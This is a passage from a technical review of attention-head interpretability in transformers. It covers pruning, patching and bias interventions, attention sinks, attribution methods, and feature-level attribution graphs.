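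The individual labels are less certain. Haider and colleagues first describe heads 6 and 13 in layer 15 as attending to the repeated name, and later as attending to the correct name and suppressing it. Similar labels may also describe different mechanisms. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared the weights of GPT-2's heads without running any text. It found that one head known to inhibit the repeated name writes in directions that the heads copying the correct name use to build their queries. That head can therefore change where the copying heads attend, which a measure of direct effects on the output would miss.

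Attention maps also cover only part of the circuit. Four of GPT-2's 12 layers lost all their heads but kept their MLPs.

### Models trained with few weights

Pruning an ordinary model can reveal simple components only if training has produced them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then trained masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the output of every deleted part with its average value.

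These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same pre-training loss. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely reduced it, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary.

One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal that marks any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type. In this circuit, the attention map is a good guide to what the head does.

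Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its heads attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. As in the proofs about bracket languages, the head is counting, but its attention map shows no obvious pattern. A later head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision.

Gao and colleagues used this account to predict an error. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it could have been wrong.

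They interpreted only three circuits this way, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also consider sparse models too inefficient to match the best ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, a far larger share than in ordinary models. It also warns that one weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so an interpretation from one task may not hold for another.

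### When pruning leaves readable heads

A narrow task probably matters most, because researchers then know which roles to look for.

Choosing components together also seems to help, and it doesn't require changing the weights. Haider and colleagues trained only the masks, so the surviving heads are unchanged, which avoids the main objection to gated pruning in translation models. On the indirect-object task, they also tested a method that ranks connections by their gradients. It removed 97% of GPT-2's connections, and the remaining circuit never chose the right name. A method that trained masks for all connections together removed 95%, and its circuit was right 95% of the time. But on a task about comparing years, both methods' circuits were right 97% of the time, so joint selection matters more for some behaviors than for others. These figures measure how well the circuits perform the tasks,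 so they don't show how easy the circuits are to interpret.

The causal check shows whether the model relies on the functions its heads appear to perform, but it doesn't make the heads readable. The BERT study used broad tasks and chose heads by a score with the weights fixed, so its failure to find special patterns is weak evidence that BERT has no readable circuits for narrower behaviors.

### Heads in retrained models

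Haider and colleagues repeated their search on Llama with five seeds and found highly consistent sets of heads. The seeds changed only the masks' starting values, whereas Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again for each run. Haider and colleagues' result shows that the search is reliable for one trained model, but it doesn't show that another training run would produce the same heads.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* tests whether similar heads reappear when a model is retrained. It covers 26 designs of GPT-like models, most of them trained 50 times from different random weights. For each head, the researchers searched the same layer of another run for the head with the most similar attention maps. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the maps have identical proportions. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about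 0.70 in the fifth, and it was lower for longer texts.

Training with AdamW, a method that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Models can therefore perform about equally well even if one has much more reproducible heads. The finding that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers is less certain, because the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

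Heads with similar attention maps can have different roles. If two heads both spread their attention evenly, their maps would be identical even if one counted brackets and the other counted commas.

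## Testing attention by intervention in current language models, 2023 to 2026

If two heads can have the same attention map but different roles, the map alone can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore increasingly use attention maps to form hypotheses, then change something inside the model and measure whether the output changes as predicted. Kadem and Zheng describe this as a move from observing correlations to testing causes. Kovaleva and colleagues already worked this way when they disabled BERT's heads, but newer interventions are more precise and are mostly used on models that generate text. In these models, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

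### Removing, patching and redirecting

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and one of its heads attends from the last word to "France".

The simplest test is to remove the head. Researchers record the probability of "Paris", set the head's output to zero and run the model again. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the head's output contributed to the prediction for this sentence. The test doesn't show what information the output contained or whether that information came from "France".

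Zero may also be an unusual value for the later layers. If, in some direction, the head adds 5 units for this sentence and 4 for an average text, setting its output to zero removes all 5, including the 4 that later layers nearly always receive. Replacing the output with the average removes only the one unit specific to this sentence. Kadem and Zheng point out that using averages reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. They also warn of backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing, so a small drop can occur because another head took over, even if the deleted head had been doing something.

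Patching tests what information a component carries. Researchers run the model on a second input, "The capital of Italy is", and save the head's output. They then rerun the sentence about France, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If "Rome" becomes more likely, the head carries information about the country. The inserted output is one the head actually produces, but patching can detect only information that differs between the two inputs. Researchers can also patch a whole layer's attention output or the full vector at one position.

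Neither test isolates the attention weights. To find out whether it matters where a head attends, researchers leave the value vectors alone and shift the weights, for example by adding a bias B to the scores s before the softmax:

**α′ = softmax(s + B)**

If "France" has an attention weight of 0.2, adding a bias of 2 to its score before the softmax multiplies the score's exponential by 7.39. This raises the weight to 0.65 and lowers the combined weight of the other tokens from 0.8 to 0.35. If the probability of "Paris" stays the same, the prediction doesn't depend on this weight within that range. Timkey and Linzen used an extreme version of this test when they forced GPT-2's subject heads to attend to a single wrong noun.

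### More attention to function words

In text-generating models, the average attention weight between two tokens falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, it is 92% lower at 80 tokens than at 5. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked whether this decline limits how well models use earlier text. They thought function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) might pass information along a sentence, in which case extra attention to these words should help models use earlier text.

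They added a bias of up to 2 to the score of every function word, in all heads and layers of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2. At the strongest setting, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA. The paper describes this as a 16–24% increase in attention mass, but that is relative to the starting weight. The average gain per word was less than 0.3% of a head's total attention.

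The bias did not consistently improve performance. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA worsened by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya describe the bias precisely but not the score that these percentage points refer to, so it is hard to judge how large the effects are.

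The intervention may also have been weak. In a head that gives 30% of its attention to function words, a bias of 2 should raise their share to 76%. The measured average rose far less, so it is unclear how much the weights changed in individual heads. Dangal and Shakya checked the change only at a distance of five tokens and acknowledge that the bias may have had less effect at the longer distances where they found no benefit.

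In another experiment, they inserted commas into the text. This damaged predictions less than inserting random content words, about a quarter as much in GPT-2 at 80 tokens, although the two were inserted at different positions. They conclude that function words help through what their vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. These explanations are hard to separate, because a token's vector can affect later positions only through heads that attend to it. The experiment shows more narrowly that raising attention to function words everywhere at once doesn't help.

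Dangal and Shakya also tested whether a steeper decline in attention goes with worse memory. Each text contained four similar facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Fall in average attention, from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first, at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
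| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In the paper's results, the model whose attention falls least remembers best. This is what the decline in attention would predict, although the paper says the difference between LLaMA and OPT runs the other way. Three models of different sizes and designs can't establish a relationship, but this experiment is not evidence against one.

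### Words a model should not say

People often find that a model told not to use a word uses it anyway. A plausible explanation is that naming the word draws attention to it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that have an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to answer each prompt without using that word, and it failed on 624 of them.

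Failures were more common when the word was already likely without the instruction. The word appeared in 5% of sampled answers when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or higher. Rana therefore compared attention among prompts for which this probability was similar. The table covers the group at 0.8 or higher and gives the attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over heads and layers.

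| Attention to | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

The forbidden word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of all failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not a good explanation of the failures. The first version of the paper did not measure the rate for successes, and Rana lists this omission among the errors that the current version corrects. The change in the word's probability is more informative, since the instruction made the word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

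Rana also measured how much each layer's attention and MLP directly raised or lowered the forbidden word's score. In the last layer, attention lowered the score by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the MLP raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention's contribution therefore differed somewhat between successes and failures, even though the average attention weights hardly did, but the MLP's contribution differed more.

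For the patching test, Rana ran each of 250 prompts with and without the instruction. At the position where the answer begins, Rana replaced the vector after one layer with the vector from the run without the instruction. This had no effect up to layer 17 (counting from 0), because later heads could still move information from the instruction's own position. In successes, patching after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and patching after layer 27 raised it by 0.38. Layer 27 is the final layer, so replacing its result necessarily restores the answer the model gives without the instruction. Most of the suppression appears only in the last few layers. Replacing one layer's attention output instead changed the probability by at most 0.10.

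Attention still matters here, because the instruction can reach the answer position only through attention heads. But the averaged weights don't distinguish the cases where the instruction works from those where it fails. A few individual heads might, but Rana leaves that test to later work.

### Attention sinks

Most text-generating models give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gives the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. The paper attributes this to the fact that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it, the same reason Clark and colleagues had suggested for BERT's attention to [SEP].

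That doesn't explain why the sink is usually the first token, which *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes to the causal mask. Every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself and so takes in no information from the rest of the text. This makes it a convenient place for surplus attention. The mask can't fully explain sinks in general, since BERT has no causal mask and still attends heavily to [SEP].

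Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace attention sinks to averaging. A head that attends equally to four unrelated value vectors outputs their average, which has a quarter of their variance. The first token has nothing to average with, so its output keeps the full variance. According to Li and colleagues, a few very active neurons in the MLPs then amplify this difference, and the model comes to use the unusual vector as an anchor. When they changed the attention mask or increased the variance of chosen tokens, sinks appeared at other positions, which is better evidence for their account than a correlation between variance and attention.

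Sinks may also be useful. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* cites work from 2025 suggesting that they keep token vectors from mixing too quickly. If the sink takes 0.8 of a head's attention and contributes almost nothing, the other tokens can change the vector only a little. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that models processing a continuous stream of text collapse when the system discards the first few tokens from memory. However, sinks may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process images and text, in which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

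On a heat map, the sink can look like the most important word, and it makes differences among the other tokens hard to see. If the first token has a weight of 0.83, another token with 0.05 looks negligible, although it receives 29% of the remaining attention. Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the rest makes those differences visible, but it also makes an inactive head look active.

Averages can also hide an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya found that LLaMA's attention fell by 87% as distance increased from 5 to 95 tokens, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens to 3.7 times its level at 5. The positions sampled at 100 tokens included the first token. Dangal and Shakya excluded that distance from their analysis, but a coarser average would have hidden the jump.

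### Explanations computed from attention

Some recent methods still compute explanations from attention weights. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would highlight as the reason for a label. Its input for each token is the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 numbers in all. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time, tested it on a third, and used F1 to measure its agreement with human highlights.

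| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet had the highest score on every task, so BERT's attention contains information about which words people find relevant, and some of that information carries over between tasks. The CoLA result is less impressive than it looks, because all 12 established methods did worse than random there and ExpNet's margin of error is ±0.079. The other methods also had to highlight a fixed number of tokens, while ExpNet could choose how many.

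Agreement with people measures plausibility, which Mihaila prefers to faithfulness because testing faithfulness by deleting words creates unnatural inputs. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as ExpNet's inputs show. BERT makes its prediction from the final vector of [CLS]. In the last layer, attention from other tokens to [CLS] changes only those tokens' vectors, which the classifier never uses. This attention makes up half of ExpNet's inputs, so that half can't have affected the prediction ExpNet is supposed to explain. On hate speech, a version that used only this half scored 0.503, better than the full network.

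*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) against the model. Voita and colleagues had used this backward-tracing method to rank heads. At an attention head, LRP has to divide credit between the attention weights and the value vectors they multiply. A variant called AttnLRP gives half to each and passes the weights' half back through the softmax. Another variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the value vectors.

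You et al. compared the results with the effect of removing each word (leave-one-out). The table shows the average correlations for BERT. Integrated gradients, the last method, averages gradients while scaling the input up from a blank one.

| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, attention weights fixed | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

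Rollout uses only attention weights and predicts almost nothing. CP-LRP uses the same weights as routes but also tracks what the value vectors and MLPs do, and it does far better on SST. Its low scores on IMDb show that even CP-LRP is only a rough guide for longer texts.

Changes in attention can still matter, since the model recomputes all its attention weights when a word is missing. You and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's lower score partly to its linear approximation of the softmax. They also show that splitting credit equally can give arbitrary results. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, it assigns the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 if one multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if one multiplies 3 by 4 first. Setting any of the numbers to zero removes the full 24.

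A different approach is to let a model learn which inputs to use. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) multiplies each item's attention-weighted contribution by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1. In a task of finding passages that support an answer, the average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors. Ranking improved only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914 on a scale up to 1. Still, the gates illustrate that an attention weight measures how much a model attends to a passage, which is different from how much the passage helps.

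### Attribution graphs and why a head attends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken a more detailed approach with attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a large set of "features", which are directions in the model's vectors that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The graph for a given prompt shows how active features influence each other and the next token. The researchers froze the attention weights at their values for that prompt to keep these influences simple enough to add up.

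The graphs therefore show what information moved between words, but not why a head moved it. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces "D", "A" and "G" back to the words they come from, but shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the method cannot show.

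Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If the token vectors behind them are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

**s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ)** + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

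One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The earlier graph showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". The new method shows that the relevant heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppose these two properties add 1.5 and 3 to the attention score for "Sally", and the only competing token has a score of 2. "Sally" then gets 92% of the attention, but would get only 38% without the aunt-or-uncle part.

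Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what the heads could match at "Sally", and the model began to predict common aunt names instead. They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of all heads, because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

In another test, researchers asked a model whether the color of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they don't. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads. Attention to "banana" shifted from the first group of heads to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is much stronger evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the proposed reason for the attention and traced the effect through the attention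 to the answer.

The method explains attention scores rather than the final weights. A token's weight also depends on the scores of competing tokens, and researchers have to look for important competitors by hand. The method can also miss a step that lies in parts of the vectors the features don't capture. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature.

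Others have since developed related methods. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) look for the small parts of token vectors that cause a head to attend from one token to another, using a single run and no replacement model. A team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention components to attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

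### From an attention map to a tested reason

Researchers who can trace features still look at attention maps. Luger, Kamath and colleagues built a viewer for attention heads (*HeadVis*, 2026) because maps are a quick way to find behavior worth testing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a head that links the two parts of years such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and links a line break to the previous one. An earlier study had found only the line-break behavior because it examined the head on a single task. When the researchers tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the maps had suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999.

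The words at each end of an attention link can also mislead. In one text about Zambia, a head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". Other examples led them to suspect that the later head links places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. With the other African countries, it mostly stayed well above that, with a median of 0.27. The two words alone would not have revealed this link, but the odd attention map prompted the experiment.

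Attention maps also help researchers find possible routes for information and narrow down where to patch, because a head can carry information from a position only if it gives that position some attention. But a low weight does not rule out a route, since a long value vector can make up for it, and a high weight may only mark an attention sink. Kamath and colleagues therefore measure a head's part in a connection by multiplying the attention weight by the effect of what the head moves.

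Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a heat map of its attention highlights the applicant's postcode. Before citing the postcode as the reason, the bank would need to know whether postcodes get less attention in approved applications, whether the heads that attend to the postcode contribute to the decision, and whether the decision changes when those heads receive a different postcode. But a simpler way to find out whether the postcode affected the decision is to change it in the application and run the model again. The attention map is useful only for investigating how the postcode's influence reached the output.
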